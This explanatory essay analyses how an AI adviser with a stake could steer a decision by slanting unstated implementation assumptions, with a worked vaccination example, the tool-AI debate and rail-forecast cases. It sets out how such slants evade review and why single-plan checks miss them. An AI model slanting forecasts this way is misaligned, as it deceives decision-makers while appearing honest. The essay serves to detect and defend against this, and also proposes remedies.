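# How an AI adviser can steer a decision by choosing how plans are assumed to be carried out

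## What an AI adviser has to assume when asked about a plan

An AI adviser is an AI system that forecasts the results of plans for people who then choose a plan and act on it. They may ask it only a single question, such as "What would happen if the county offered free home insulation to every low-income household?" This leaves out most of what will decide the outcome, including who will fit the insulation, whether those crews have done the work before, when they will start, how much money the county has set aside, what happens when it runs out, whether anyone will inspect the finished houses, and whether the next county board will keep the programme going. Each of these is an implementation detail, something that affects a plan's result but is not stated in the question.

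To forecast heating bills, the adviser has to take some view of these details. An implementation assumption is the value it gives to a detail, or the probabilities it assigns to several possible values. An assumption is defensible if a competent reviewer who saw only that assumption would accept it as reasonable. Most details have more than one defensible assumption. For example, the adviser could reasonably assume that the crews will be experienced, or that they will be novices because a large programme will have to hire.

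This latitude does little harm unless the adviser has a stake, which is anything that makes it prefer one decision to another. An adviser with a stake can assume good crews and steady funding for the plan it favours, and novices and budget cuts for the rival plan. Such a pattern of assumptions is a slant, and it can change the decision even if each assumption would pass review.

### Where the freedom lies

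A standard identity of probability theory locates the adviser's room for manoeuvre. Number the ways in which the county could carry out the plan k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that exactly one of these versions will come about. Then

P(result | plan) = Σₖ P(k | plan) × P(result | plan, k)

The last factor is the chance of the result if the county carries out version k, with its particular crews, budget and starting date. Records of earlier programmes often give direct evidence about this chance. The factor P(k | plan) is the weight on version k, the chance that the county will carry out the plan in that way. The weights add up to one. Most of the adviser's freedom is in choosing these weights, because a new plan has no record of how people carried it out.

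The forecast for a plan is a weighted average of the forecasts for its possible versions, so it lies between the worst and the best of them. If there are only two versions, a good one and a poor one, moving an amount δ of weight from the poor version to the good one raises the forecast by δ times the difference between their chances of success. An adviser slanting its forecast therefore gains most from details that are both uncertain and important. Reviewers will also tolerate the widest range of views on these details. Modest shifts on several details can reverse the ranking of two plans, as a simple calculation with two vaccination plans shows.

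Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments call the same difficulty "multiple versions of treatment". VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as their example. If a hospital has three surgeons, a patient has three possible outcomes under surgery, one for each surgeon, and "the outcome under surgery" has no single value until someone specifies who operates. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know the average outcome across surgeons, although each surgeon could be treated as a separate treatment. A health authority comparing surgery with radiation also wants the average, because the best surgeon cannot operate on everyone.

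In past data, how often patients received each version of a treatment determines its weight. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the usual methods recover the treatment's overall effect even if nobody recorded the versions, provided that the analyst adjusts for the usual confounding factors and for anything that influences both who gets the treatment and which version they get. The result reflects how the hospital assigned surgeons. An adviser that forecasts an untried plan has no such pattern to draw on and must supply the weights itself. Even with past data, "treatment is better than control on average" is true only for the current way of assigning versions. A different way could reverse the ranking if the best version of the control is one that patients now rarely receive.

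An example in the same paper closely resembles the adviser's position. Taubman and colleagues had asked in 2008 how much coronary heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. They answered for two regimes. In one, people who had exercised less now do exactly 30 minutes. In the other, each of them gets a number of minutes drawn at random from similar people who already exercise for 30 minutes or more. Both regimes fit the question as worded. If longer exercise protects the heart better, the random draw gives a forecast of less heart disease, and a reviewer who saw only one of the assumptions would have little reason to object to it.

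Doing nothing can also mean different things. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026), a paper on measuring the effects of US state laws, points out that states without a given law may have different status quo policies. An adviser biased against the insulation plan can make it look worse by assuming a favorable version of the status quo, without changing its forecast for the plan itself.

An adviser cannot list every version of a plan, because each version can always be specified more precisely. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) quotes the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's remark that this process "never ends". "Experienced crews", for example, covers crews with two years of experience and crews with twenty, so even P(result | plan, k), the forecast for a single version, depends on assumptions about the crews. A partial list still helps. *Identification and Estimation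 under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) observes that policymakers want to know which implementation works and whether some versions do harm. A single average hides both. An adviser that reports a forecast for each version has less room to slant its advice than one that reports only the average, though it still chooses which versions to list.

### Why the question has no single right reading

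The meaning of the phrase "what would happen if" does not settle the weights. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar commanding in a modern war. One speaker may say that he would use the atom bomb, and another that he would use catapults. Either answer is acceptable, depending on whether the speaker assumes the modern arsenal or Caesar's own. Philosophers have since produced many theories of such conditionals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) still refers to "deep unanswered questions".

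Decision theorists have two main ways of making the phrase precise, and they can give different weights to versions of the same plan. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes both. On the evidential reading, one treats the plan's adoption as evidence about what else is likely to be true. A county that adopts a large insulation programme probably has money and committed officials, so the well-funded versions get more weight. On the causal reading, one imagines setting the decision to "adopt" while leaving everything that led up to it unchanged. The budget stays at its present level unless adoption itself would raise it.

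The causal reading seems better for a board that wants to know what its vote would cause, because the vote does not make the county rich. Soares and Fallenstein show how the evidential reading can mislead. Their example is an agent that almost always takes a poor action, and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. On the evidential reading, this agent should treat the best action as a sign of damage and pay to have itself reset. But the causal reading requires somebody to draw a diagram of what causes what. That person has to decide, for example, whether a vote for the plan would make the state government more willing to spend money. An adviser can draw that arrow for one plan and leave it out for the other. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning does not yet exist.

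The board and its adviser also consider the plan from different points of view. Benja Fallenstein's post *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes the world you imagine while deciding whether to do X (a first-person counterfactual) from the world you imagine while judging whether another agent should have done X (a third-person counterfactual). A board member who asks "what if we did this?" can settle details as she goes along. If the plan needs an inspector, she decides to hire one. The adviser is reasoning about someone else's choices, so it has to predict whether the board will hire an inspector. "You probably won't" may be a reasonable forecast, but it is poor advice for a board that could decide to hire one.

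Fallenstein proposed a formal test for the third-person case. Roughly, an action leads to an outcome if one can prove that the action implies the outcome and cannot prove that the agent will avoid the action. If the proofs leave several outcomes open, the test returns no answer. This usually happens with a one-sentence plan, because its wording is compatible with both warm houses and mouldy ones. Fallenstein considered it a merit that the test fails visibly in such cases, but expected that in other cases it would return an answer that seems wrong. An adviser that must always produce a number cannot withhold an answer when the plan leaves several outcomes open.

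In 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, noticed another ambiguity, this one in the forecasting program. The program might predict what happens if humans carry out an action, or what happens if its own computation outputs that action. The second prediction includes the effect of giving the advice. If the adviser announces that the insulation programme will succeed, the board may fund it properly and good installers may apply, which makes success more likely. A forecast of failure can likewise make failure more likely. An adviser that interprets the question in the second way can defend favourable assumptions about the plan it prefers by arguing that its endorsement will make them true.

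### The argument over tool AI

That comment belonged to a debate about whether an AI that only gives advice would have any motive to mislead. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes Karnofsky's sketch of such a system as a short program. The program works out what the user wants, calls a "prediction_function" to find the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the best score. Karnofsky asked which part worried Tallinn, who named the prediction function. Tallinn then asked how easily someone could turn a powerful predictor into a system that acts. The prediction function also contains the weights of the formula. It takes a short description of an action,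 makes every assumption about staffing and money, and returns an outcome.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the case in public, using Google Maps as his model. Google Maps scores routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out the best action itself. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect intentional trickery, because the program contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world. He also distinguished a tool from an Oracle, the kind of question-answering AI that the institute's researchers had discussed. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky complained that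 such discussions assumed an Oracle had goals and was trapped in a box.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the last line of the program, which reports the leading action, "isn't exactly a trivial step". A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read, so the system needs some criterion for selecting which explanation the user sees. If the criterion is how good the resulting outcome is, Yudkowsky wrote, the system might tell the user something false because acting on it leads to an outcome the system rates highly.

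Karnofsky's reasoning holds for the system he described. A program with no preference among outcomes may fill in a plan's missing details badly, but it has no outcome to slant them towards. His reasoning depends, though, on programmers being able to write the calculating step and the reporting step as separate pieces of code. Developers train today's language models instead, and no one can point to the place in the resulting model where forecasting ends and reporting begins. Yudkowsky's criticism of the reporting step applies equally to the calculating step, where the system can steer the user without saying anything false, because the user left the details open.

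### Where a stake comes from

Training may give an AI adviser a goal that nobody intended. Suppose a developer trains it on ratings from officials, and the officials give higher ratings to reports that recommend action. The adviser may then favour ambitious plans on every subject, and its users would have no particular reason to look for this preference.

Developers may also create a stake by rewarding accuracy. They usually use a proper scoring rule, a formula that bases a forecaster's reward on the probability it reported and what then happened. The formula is designed so that the forecaster earns the highest expected reward by reporting its true belief, but this is guaranteed only if the forecaster has nothing else at stake.

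Advice breaks that condition because the forecast influences which event the forecaster will have to predict. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. An honest forecaster who gives a plan a 50% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.25. At 95% or 5%, the expected penalty is only 0.0475. An adviser trying to minimise its penalty therefore has reason to prefer a plan whose result is easy to foresee, whether that result is success or failure. Tallinn made the underlying point in 2011 that an oracle that maximises the probability that its answer is true already has an implicit goal. Yudkowsky's reply borrows an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the system answers that death is near and certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no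 cost. One proposed remedy is to reward an oracle only in erasure events, when nobody reads its answer.

Finally, the stake may belong to the operator, the company or agency that runs the adviser and sets its instructions. A firm that sells insulation could run the system that the county consults. Karnofsky granted in 2011 that a powerful advisory system would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but that user would at least know what purpose the system serves, while the county board would not.

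### Slant, error and lies

An adviser that overestimates every crew in every plan is making an honest error, even though the error may favour a plan that depends more on crews. The assumptions are slanted if they depend on the adviser's stake in the decision, so that with the opposite preference it would have favoured the other plan. A single report seldom reveals this, because the reader cannot see what the adviser would have assumed if its interest had been different.

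A lie about facts is easier to catch than a slanted assumption about how a plan will be carried out. If the adviser reports forty certified installers in the county and the register lists twelve, a reviewer can find the error with one telephone call. There is no such register for checking the claim that "crews will probably be experienced." The adviser may have estimated the chance at 40% and reported 70%, which is dishonest, but a reviewer who finds both figures reasonable has no grounds to correct it. Training may also have slanted the assumptions themselves, in which case the slanted figure is the system's only estimate, and asking it to be sincere will not produce another.

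## A worked example: two vaccination plans and one slanted adviser

In this invented example, a slight slant is enough to change a decision. A city wants more of its residents to get a seasonal vaccine and can pay for one of two plans. Plan A sends mobile clinics to neighbourhoods where few people have had the vaccine. Under plan B, pharmacies give the vaccine and the city writes to everyone who has missed it. The city asks an AI adviser to forecast how many more people each plan would vaccinate. The adviser prefers plan A, and the city will adopt whichever plan has the higher forecast.

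The question leaves out who will staff the plan and when it will start. On average, plan A vaccinates 40 thousand more people and plan B 46 thousand. For either plan, good staffing raises the result by 6 thousand and poor staffing lowers it by 6 thousand, while an early start adds 4 thousand and a late one subtracts 4 thousand. Good and poor staffing are equally likely, as are early and late starts, and staffing and timing are independent. A therefore has four equally likely results (50, 42, 38 and 30 thousand), and so does B (56, 48, 44 and 36 thousand).

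The numbers are fictional, but real programmes depend on such details. The review *School-based vaccination programmes* covers a US study of H1N1 influenza vaccination that linked higher uptake in schools to holding clinics earlier in the season. *Optimization of Vaccination Clinics to Improve Staffing Decisions for COVID-19* uses a simulation to estimate the minimum staff that clinics would need to reach a booster target within three months.

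### Four answers to the same question

The adviser could answer the city in any of these ways (forecasts in thousands of people):

| Assumptions | Plan A | Plan B | City chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for both plans | 40 | 46 | B |
| Staffing and timing kind to A, harsh to B | 50 | 36 | A |
| Timing kind to A, harsh to B; staffing average | 44 | 42 | A |
| Averages for A; staffing and timing harsh to B | 40 | 36 | A |

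The first answer is honest. In the second, the adviser assumes good staffing and an early start for the clinics, and poor staffing and a late start for the pharmacies. Each of these combinations has a one in four chance, so a reviewer could hardly call either far-fetched. In the third, the adviser leaves staffing alone and assumes only that the clinics will start early and the pharmacies late. This shifts the comparison by 8 thousand in the clinics' favor, which is enough to overcome B's lead of 6 thousand.

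In the fourth answer, the adviser is completely honest about A, the plan it prefers, and too pessimistic only about B. The city chooses A, which averages 40 thousand vaccinations, as forecast. The city has lost 6 thousand vaccinations on average, even though the only forecast anyone can check was accurate.

### Harshness to a rejected plan leaves no trace

An adviser that gives the second answer to many cities will acquire a bad record, because it forecasts 50 thousand each time and the clinics average 40 thousand. An adviser that gives the fourth answer to the same cities will have an excellent record, because none of them carries out plan B and so none learns that the forecast of 36 thousand was 10 thousand too low. Similarly, if a judge denies a defendant bail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his trial. This lack of evidence about the rejected option also underlies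 a theorem about how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision.

Mistakes of this kind persist even when nobody wants them to. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect: people return to options they overrate and discover the mistake, but they avoid options they underrate and so don't correct it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even when people only sample an option less, rather than avoiding it completely. In its example, a learner draws two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of all the learner's draws has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. A bad start keeps most of its weight in that average because only one later draw dilutes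 it.

The city is an extreme case of Denrell's learner because it takes no further samples of plan B. Its bad impression of the plan came from the adviser rather than from chance.

People sometimes lose their bias against a neglected option when they can easily return to it. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two identical bags, after first draws arranged to make one bag seem better. Participants who could win points showed no lasting bias, but there were signs that the bias lasted in a second experiment, where the aim was to avoid losses. Participants could switch bags at any time, whereas a city that has spent its vaccination budget on mobile clinics would have to wait for another year's money, or set some aside for a pharmacy trial in a few districts.

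### The condition for a successful slant

Write a for the honest forecast of plan A and b for that of plan B, and let g = b − a be the honest gap, with B ahead. The half-range of a plan is the furthest that defensible assumptions can move its forecast up or down from the honest value. Call the half-ranges h_A and h_B. The kindest defensible forecast for A is a + h_A, and the harshest for B is b − h_B. The city chooses A if

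a + h_A > b − h_B

which is the same as

h_A + h_B > g

The adviser can make A look better than B when the two plans' half-ranges add up to more than B's honest lead. Here they add up to 10 + 10 = 20 thousand, and B's lead is 6 thousand. Slanting only the timing for both plans would also be enough, because it shifts the gap by 4 + 4 = 8 thousand. So would slanting only B's estimate, which shifts the gap by 10 thousand. By slanting both details for both plans, the adviser could make A win even if B were 19 thousand ahead.

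These answers treat each detail as settled, which a careful reader might question. "The pharmacies will start late" sounds too certain. The adviser can avoid this by reporting probabilities instead. Suppose it gives a weight of p, rather than the honest 50%, to the setting of each detail that helps its case, meaning the good setting for A and the bad one for B. The forecasts become

A: a + (2p − 1) × h_A

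B: b − (2p − 1) × h_B

and A comes out ahead if

p > ½ + g / (2 × (h_A + h_B))

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is ½ + 6/40, or 65%, so moving each weight from 50% to just over 65% is enough to put A ahead of B. At 66%, the forecasts are 43.2 thousand for A and 42.8 thousand for B. Each is 3.2 thousand from the honest figure, while staffing and timing can move the result by 10 thousand either way.

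A figure of 66% would be hard to prove wrong. If the true chance of an early start is 50%, the city would need records of about forty comparable programmes before the difference between 50% and 66% reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. An adviser that keeps its forecast for A honest has to slant its forecast for B more, giving more than 80% to each bad setting. This gives it a cleaner record but makes its account of the pharmacies less plausible.

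Human advisers also seem to stray further from the truth when the facts leave more room to. *Stretching the Truth* describes four experiments on people who had a motive to misreport uncertain information. The uncertainty and vagueness of that information limited how far they misreported it. The half-range sets a similar limit for an adviser that has to keep its assumptions defensible.

### Why each forecast can be sound and the comparison unsound

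The city bases its choice on the difference between the two forecasts, which in the second answer puts A ahead by 14 thousand. One reviewer could check and approve the forecast of 50 thousand for A, and another the forecast of 36 thousand for B, without either of them checking whether A is likely to beat B.

If the two plans' results are independent, there are sixteen equally likely combinations, and A does better than B in five of them. The adviser chose one of those five, A's best result with B's worst, and presented it as the forecast.

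Suppose instead that both plans would use the same pool of nurses and start on the same date. Then good staffing helps both and a late start hurts both, and B stays ahead by 6 thousand in every case. A could still reach 50 thousand and B could still get only 36 thousand, but not under the same conditions, so A can't lead by 14 thousand. The adviser got that lead by assuming different conditions for the clinics than for the pharmacies.

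Decision theorists have rules for both situations. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing when a probability is known only to within a range. Interval dominance ranks B above A only if B's lowest expected value is higher than A's highest. Here B's lowest is 36 and A's highest is 50, so interval dominance leaves the choice open. Maximality ranks B above A if B has the higher expected value under every permissible assumption, with the same assumption applied to both options. With shared nurses and a shared start date, maximality picks B. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, judges maximality "better founded and more useful" than interval dominance, which it calls strong dominance.

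Ordinary checks can miss the problem because they test one plan at a time. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising spending proposals, asks analysts, at a minimum, to do a sensitivity analysis of the preferred option and calculate its switching values. A switching value is how far an assumption must change before the option stops being good value, for example because another option overtakes it. In the adviser's second answer, A leads B by 50 to 36. If A starts late, its forecast falls to 42. If it starts early but is poorly staffed, its forecast falls to 38. A is still ahead in both cases, so it passes. The analyst would have to reverse both assumptions at once, or look at how the adviser treated B, to find out how weak A's lead is.

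The same guidance requires analysts to correct for optimism by reducing expected benefits, preferably in line with the organisation's past forecasting errors. A 20% reduction would bring the forecast for A from 50 to the correct 40. The same reduction would lower the forecast for B, which was already too low, from 36 to 28.8. Past errors are also a poor guide to overly harsh forecasts, because they come only from proposals that somebody carried out.

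The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Phase: Analyze alternatives*, also says that analysts should test how sensitive the estimates are for every alternative and use a consistent method to compare their risks. In the example, this would give the city a range of 30 to 50 for A and 36 to 56 for B, which is much better than only a single figure of 50 for A and 36 for B.

### What happens as details multiply

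A real plan has many more than two open details. Suppose each one can move its plan's result up or down by 2 thousand. With one detail per plan, the adviser can shift the comparison by at most 2 + 2 = 4 thousand, too little to overcome a gap of 6 thousand. Two per plan are enough, but the adviser would have to assign each favourable setting a probability above 87.5%. That threshold drops to 65% with five details per plan and 57.5% with ten.

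A longer list of details gives the adviser more room to steer the forecast, even if it only divides the same uncertainty into smaller pieces. Staffing and timing together give each plan's result a standard deviation of about 7.2 thousand, the square root of 6² + 4². Sixteen equal, independent details would produce the same standard deviation if each moved the result by 1.8 thousand. But if the adviser sets all sixteen in one direction, the forecast moves by 16 × 1.8, or nearly 29 thousand, compared with 10 thousand when there were two details. Weights of just over 55% are now enough to reverse the ranking.

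The chance that all sixteen details turn out favourably is 1 in 65,536. A reviewer who calculates this will reject the combination, but one who checks the assumptions one by one will find each as likely as not.

Specialists in environmental risk have long known a version of this problem that arises from caution, without any hidden preference. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, considers an estimate of risk that multiplies several independent inputs. If the analyst uses a cautiously high value for each, the product is much more cautious than any of them, by an amount that depends on the number of inputs. For instance, if four equally variable inputs have logarithms that follow a bell curve, setting each at its 95th percentile puts the product at about its 99.95th. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* similarly criticizes how the Environmental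 Protection Agency assessed polluted sites in the United States. It argues that the agency decided what share of the exposed population could exceed its cancer risk goal, but then specified methods and exposure factors in its guidance that missed that level.

### When the slant fails

If plan B were expected to vaccinate 62 thousand more people instead of 46 thousand, the gap between the honest forecasts would be 22 thousand. The most favorable forecast for A would still be 50 thousand and the least favorable for B would be 52 thousand, so the city would choose B whatever the adviser assumed. This is another case of interval dominance, which ranks B above A exactly when no defensible slant could put A level or ahead. A city that asked for the full range of each forecast could therefore see whether a slant could have determined its choice, without knowing which plan the adviser prefers.

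The city can also narrow the ranges by settling details itself. If its question states the staffing and the start date for both plans, the adviser has nothing left to assume and B wins by 6 thousand. If the city specifies only that both plans will have good staffing, the honest forecasts are 46 thousand for A and 52 thousand for B, but the adviser can still use timing to report 50 and 48. If the city also fixes an average start date for either plan, the remaining half-range is 4 thousand, which is less than the gap of 6 thousand, so A cannot catch up. The city can therefore leave some details open, as long as their half-ranges add up to less than the gap.

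A city that sees the forecasts before settling a plan's details may choose details to suit them. GAO's *Phase: Initialize the AOA process* (AOA stands for analysis of alternatives) tells the customer to define and weight the selection criteria before the analysis starts, and warns that bias can otherwise enter. *Constructed Criteria*, a paper on job discrimination, gives experimental support for this from three studies in which participants assigned male and female applicants to stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

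### Would a reader notice the unequal assumptions?

An attentive reader of the third answer might ask why the clinics start early and the pharmacies late. The difference is easy to spot in this example because both plans have the same two details, with the same effects. Real plans seldom match so closely. Mobile clinics need vans, drivers and places to park. Pharmacies need contracts and spare counter time, and the letters need correct addresses. "Good staffing" means something different for a van than for a pharmacy, and there may be no common standard for judging which assumption is more favorable.

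The evidence on such plans also leaves room for disagreement. *The impact of targeted local outreach clinics to improve COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found little sign that outreach clinics in South West England raised uptake among people living within a mile, beyond the doses given in the clinics themselves. The clinics may have had no wider effect, the one-mile limit may have been too crude to detect one, or the many other vaccination sites open at the time may have hidden it. An adviser that favours clinics could choose the last explanation and add that a future campaign will have fewer other sites. An adviser that opposes them could choose the first and cite the study's recommendation that health commissioners not count on a wider effect. Duong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Mobile Vaccine Clinics on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake*, mention increases in several countries but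 a limited effect on overall vaccination rates in the United States, so either adviser could also find a precedent. The pharmacy plan has no obvious counterpart to these disputes.

Trials that compare two drugs face this difficulty because a milligram of one is not equivalent to a milligram of the other. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* reviews trials of newer drugs for schizophrenia and related illnesses. Of the six studies that pharmaceutical companies supported, five found differences that favoured the supporter's drug, and one found the drugs equally effective. The review does not trace these results to dosing, but it raises the question of equivalent doses for CATIE, a large set of trials. CATIE's researchers divided the maximum daily dose of each drug among four identical-looking capsules. This puts every drug on the same scale, but the comparison is fair only if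 the maximum doses are comparable, and specialists can disagree about that.

The vaccination plans are also hard to compare under equal assumptions. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on managing an invasive species, uses interval dominance because the choice of method itself affects the chance of success. The city is in a similar position if the clinics' chance of finding drivers is unrelated to the pharmacies' chance of finding counter time. It can compare the two plans' ranges but cannot hold the details equal across them, so it would need other ways to expose a slant, such as asking again with the adviser's stake reversed.

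Even where the same assumptions can be applied to every option, doing so does not always prevent a slant. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a second pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The second bet has the highest expected payoff if the chance of heads is below 40%, the third if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the first if it is above two thirds. An adviser could therefore make any of the bets look best by choosing a suitable figure within the range and applying it to all three.

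## Human advisers: rail forecasts and laboratory experiments

Human advisers with a stake in the decision filled in the missing details of plans long before AI systems could. Urban railways are the best-documented case. They cost billions, and once the trains run, anyone can compare ridership with the forecast. But ridership can't show what the forecasters believed, so economists have also studied slanted advice in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the adviser's stake and knows the truth.

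### Dallas

Dallas Area Rapid Transit (DART), the city's public transport agency, asked voters to approve a 91-mile rail system costing $2.6 billion. The economist John Kain described the campaign in *Deception in Dallas* (1990). He criticised two sets of forecasts that favoured rail, calling the ridership forecasts optimistic and the land-use forecasts, which predict where people will live and work, "clearly unrealistic".

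Land use is an implementation detail that few voters would think to ask about. Most passengers won't travel far to reach a station, so the same model forecasts more passengers if an analyst assumes that more homes and offices will be built beside the line. Nobody can prove the forecast wrong on polling day, because those buildings don't exist yet.

Other analyses indicated that DART's rail system would carry only slightly more riders than a bus system with no improvements. According to Kain, DART tried to conceal this. When a citizens' group obtained the findings, the agency tried to mislead voters about their significance and released cost-effectiveness figures based on older ridership forecasts that were clearly wrong. Voters rejected the plan.

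The concealment is the best evidence of motive, because an agency that hides an analysis must know what is in it. Honest error might explain the land-use forecasts but not the concealment. Lave (1991), an economist writing in the magazine TR News, quotes Kain as saying that similar abuses are "commonplace" and occur in virtually every metropolitan area, but the Dallas case alone can't establish that.

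### Forecasts compared with results

Pickrell wrote *Urban Rail Transit Projects* (1990) for the federal agency that gave grants for public transport. The report compared forecast ridership and costs with the actual figures for rail projects in the United States. It was one of several small-sample studies that found a strong tendency to overestimate traffic.

Supporters of rail objected to both Pickrell's data and his conclusion. *Response to the Pickrell Report on Ridership and Costs* (1990) called his projections and comparison data "highly interpreted". It argued that readers had to trust that he had made hundreds of choices about data impartially, and cited his earlier writing against rail as a reason for doubt. The complaint has some force, because an auditor has to decide which of several forecasts to judge a project against, which year's passengers to count and what to include in the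 cost. An auditor with a stake in the result could slant these choices too.

A reply in TR News (1991) disputed that better forecasts would have changed decisions. It quotes a speaker who asked whether Portland's officials would have voted differently if they had expected their Banfield line to cost $210 million rather than $172 million. The speaker thought decision makers cared more about ridership, urban development and air quality in ten or twenty years than about ridership on opening day. That may be true of Portland, where the overrun was 22%, but it fits Dallas less well, since DART would have had little reason to hide a forecast that could not affect the vote.

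Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, assembled a much larger sample of 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared first-year traffic with the forecast available when the decision to build was made. They considered 485 projects and rejected 275 because the data were unclear, inadequate or not comparable. The rail figures below exclude two German lines that they treated as statistical outliers.

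| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51.4% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21.3% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% above forecast | none | 28.4% |

The average rail shortfall means that forecasts were about double the actual traffic, or 106% too high. Including the two German lines lowers the average shortfall to 39.5% and the overestimate to 65%. The error is still large, but those two lines change the average considerably because the sample has only 27.

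Planners underestimated costs, which favoured building. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* gives average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The cost and passenger figures come from different samples, but a railway with the average error in both would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners forecast.

### Lies, optimism or plain error

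Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the rail errors indicate intent. Rail forecasts nearly always missed in the direction that helped promoters, while road forecasts missed in both directions, as one would expect from ordinary uncertainty. Rail forecasts also did not improve over 30 years. When the researchers collected explanations for the errors, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the two leading causes for rail but not a main cause for road.

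The list of causes is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers 234 projects, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected explanations themselves for only 16. For the rest, they relied on earlier studies, including an article by the planning scholar Martin Wachs on advocacy in forecasting, and could not always tell project managers' explanations from other researchers' conclusions. Some of the entries for deliberate slant may therefore be the conclusions of earlier critics.

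One-sided errors don't prove intent either, as the same paper shows with Danish roads. Between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, the average error in road traffic forecasts grew from 3% to 55%, because traffic far exceeded expectations. Forecasters had seen traffic fall during the oil crises and all wrongly assumed that the change would last, which could push their forecasts in the same direction without anyone intending it.

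Choosing among projects can also produce one-sided errors. Suppose three proposed railways would each carry 100 thousand passengers a week, and honest forecasters are equally likely to predict 50 thousand or 150 thousand for each. The government funds the line with the highest forecast. In seven cases out of eight, at least one forecast is 150 thousand, so the funded line carries fewer passengers than predicted. That rate is close to the nine in ten in the rail sample, which contains only projects that were built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that rail projects usually compete harder for funds than roads do. They see this as a motive to exaggerate, but it would also make selection among honest forecasts more severe.

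This explanation accounts less well for the size of the errors. The winning forecast in the example is 37.5% too high on average, while the real rail forecasts were about twice the actual traffic. Honest forecasters would have to be very inaccurate for selection alone to produce errors this large.

The lack of improvement over 30 years is harder to interpret. It could mean that forecasters benefit from overestimating, since otherwise they should have learned from seeing lines fall short of forecasts. It could also reflect inexperience, because many cities plan their first urban railway with a team that has never forecast one before and may not have learned from other cities' mistakes.

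Optimism is the hardest explanation to distinguish from deceit, because a sincere planner and a dishonest one can write the same report. Internal records can tell them apart, as in Dallas, where the agency had seen an unfavourable analysis. Forecasts of the same line by people who gain nothing from it would show whether having a stake affects the forecast, but not whether the promoters were sincere. If forecasts improve after a change in funding rules removes the reward for exaggeration, but the method stays the same, plain error can't be the whole explanation.

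Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite early results from a US federal study in which 68% of 19 new rail projects carried less than 80% of the forecast passengers, compared with 84% of projects in their own sample. Forecasts for federally funded lines later improved further, partly because construction took less time, leaving less to go wrong, and partly because forecasters came to see their work less as promotion.

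### Replacing assumptions with a record

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting to planners who want accurate forecasts. This method starts from the results of similar projects instead of the details of the present one. The idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. Team members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had all taken at least seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

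The expert knew all this when he made his first estimate, but he had been thinking about the plan, its people and its likely obstacles, as most planners do. To make a reference class forecast, a planner chooses a class of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and works out where the new project belongs in it.

Forecasting from the results of past railways takes away much of an adviser's freedom to choose assumptions about how a plan will be carried out. The average result already reflects good and bad crews, budgets and delays in proportion to how often they occurred. An adviser who says this line will have better crews has to explain why earlier promoters, who often said the same, were wrong.

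An adviser still has some freedom to steer the forecast by choosing the reference class. Suppose promoters forecast 100 thousand passengers a week. Correcting this by the average shortfall in the rail sample gives 48.6 thousand without the two German lines and 60.5 thousand with them. An adviser who favours the railway therefore has a reason to judge the German lines highly comparable. The class should be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, but these aims conflict, and reasonable people can balance them differently.

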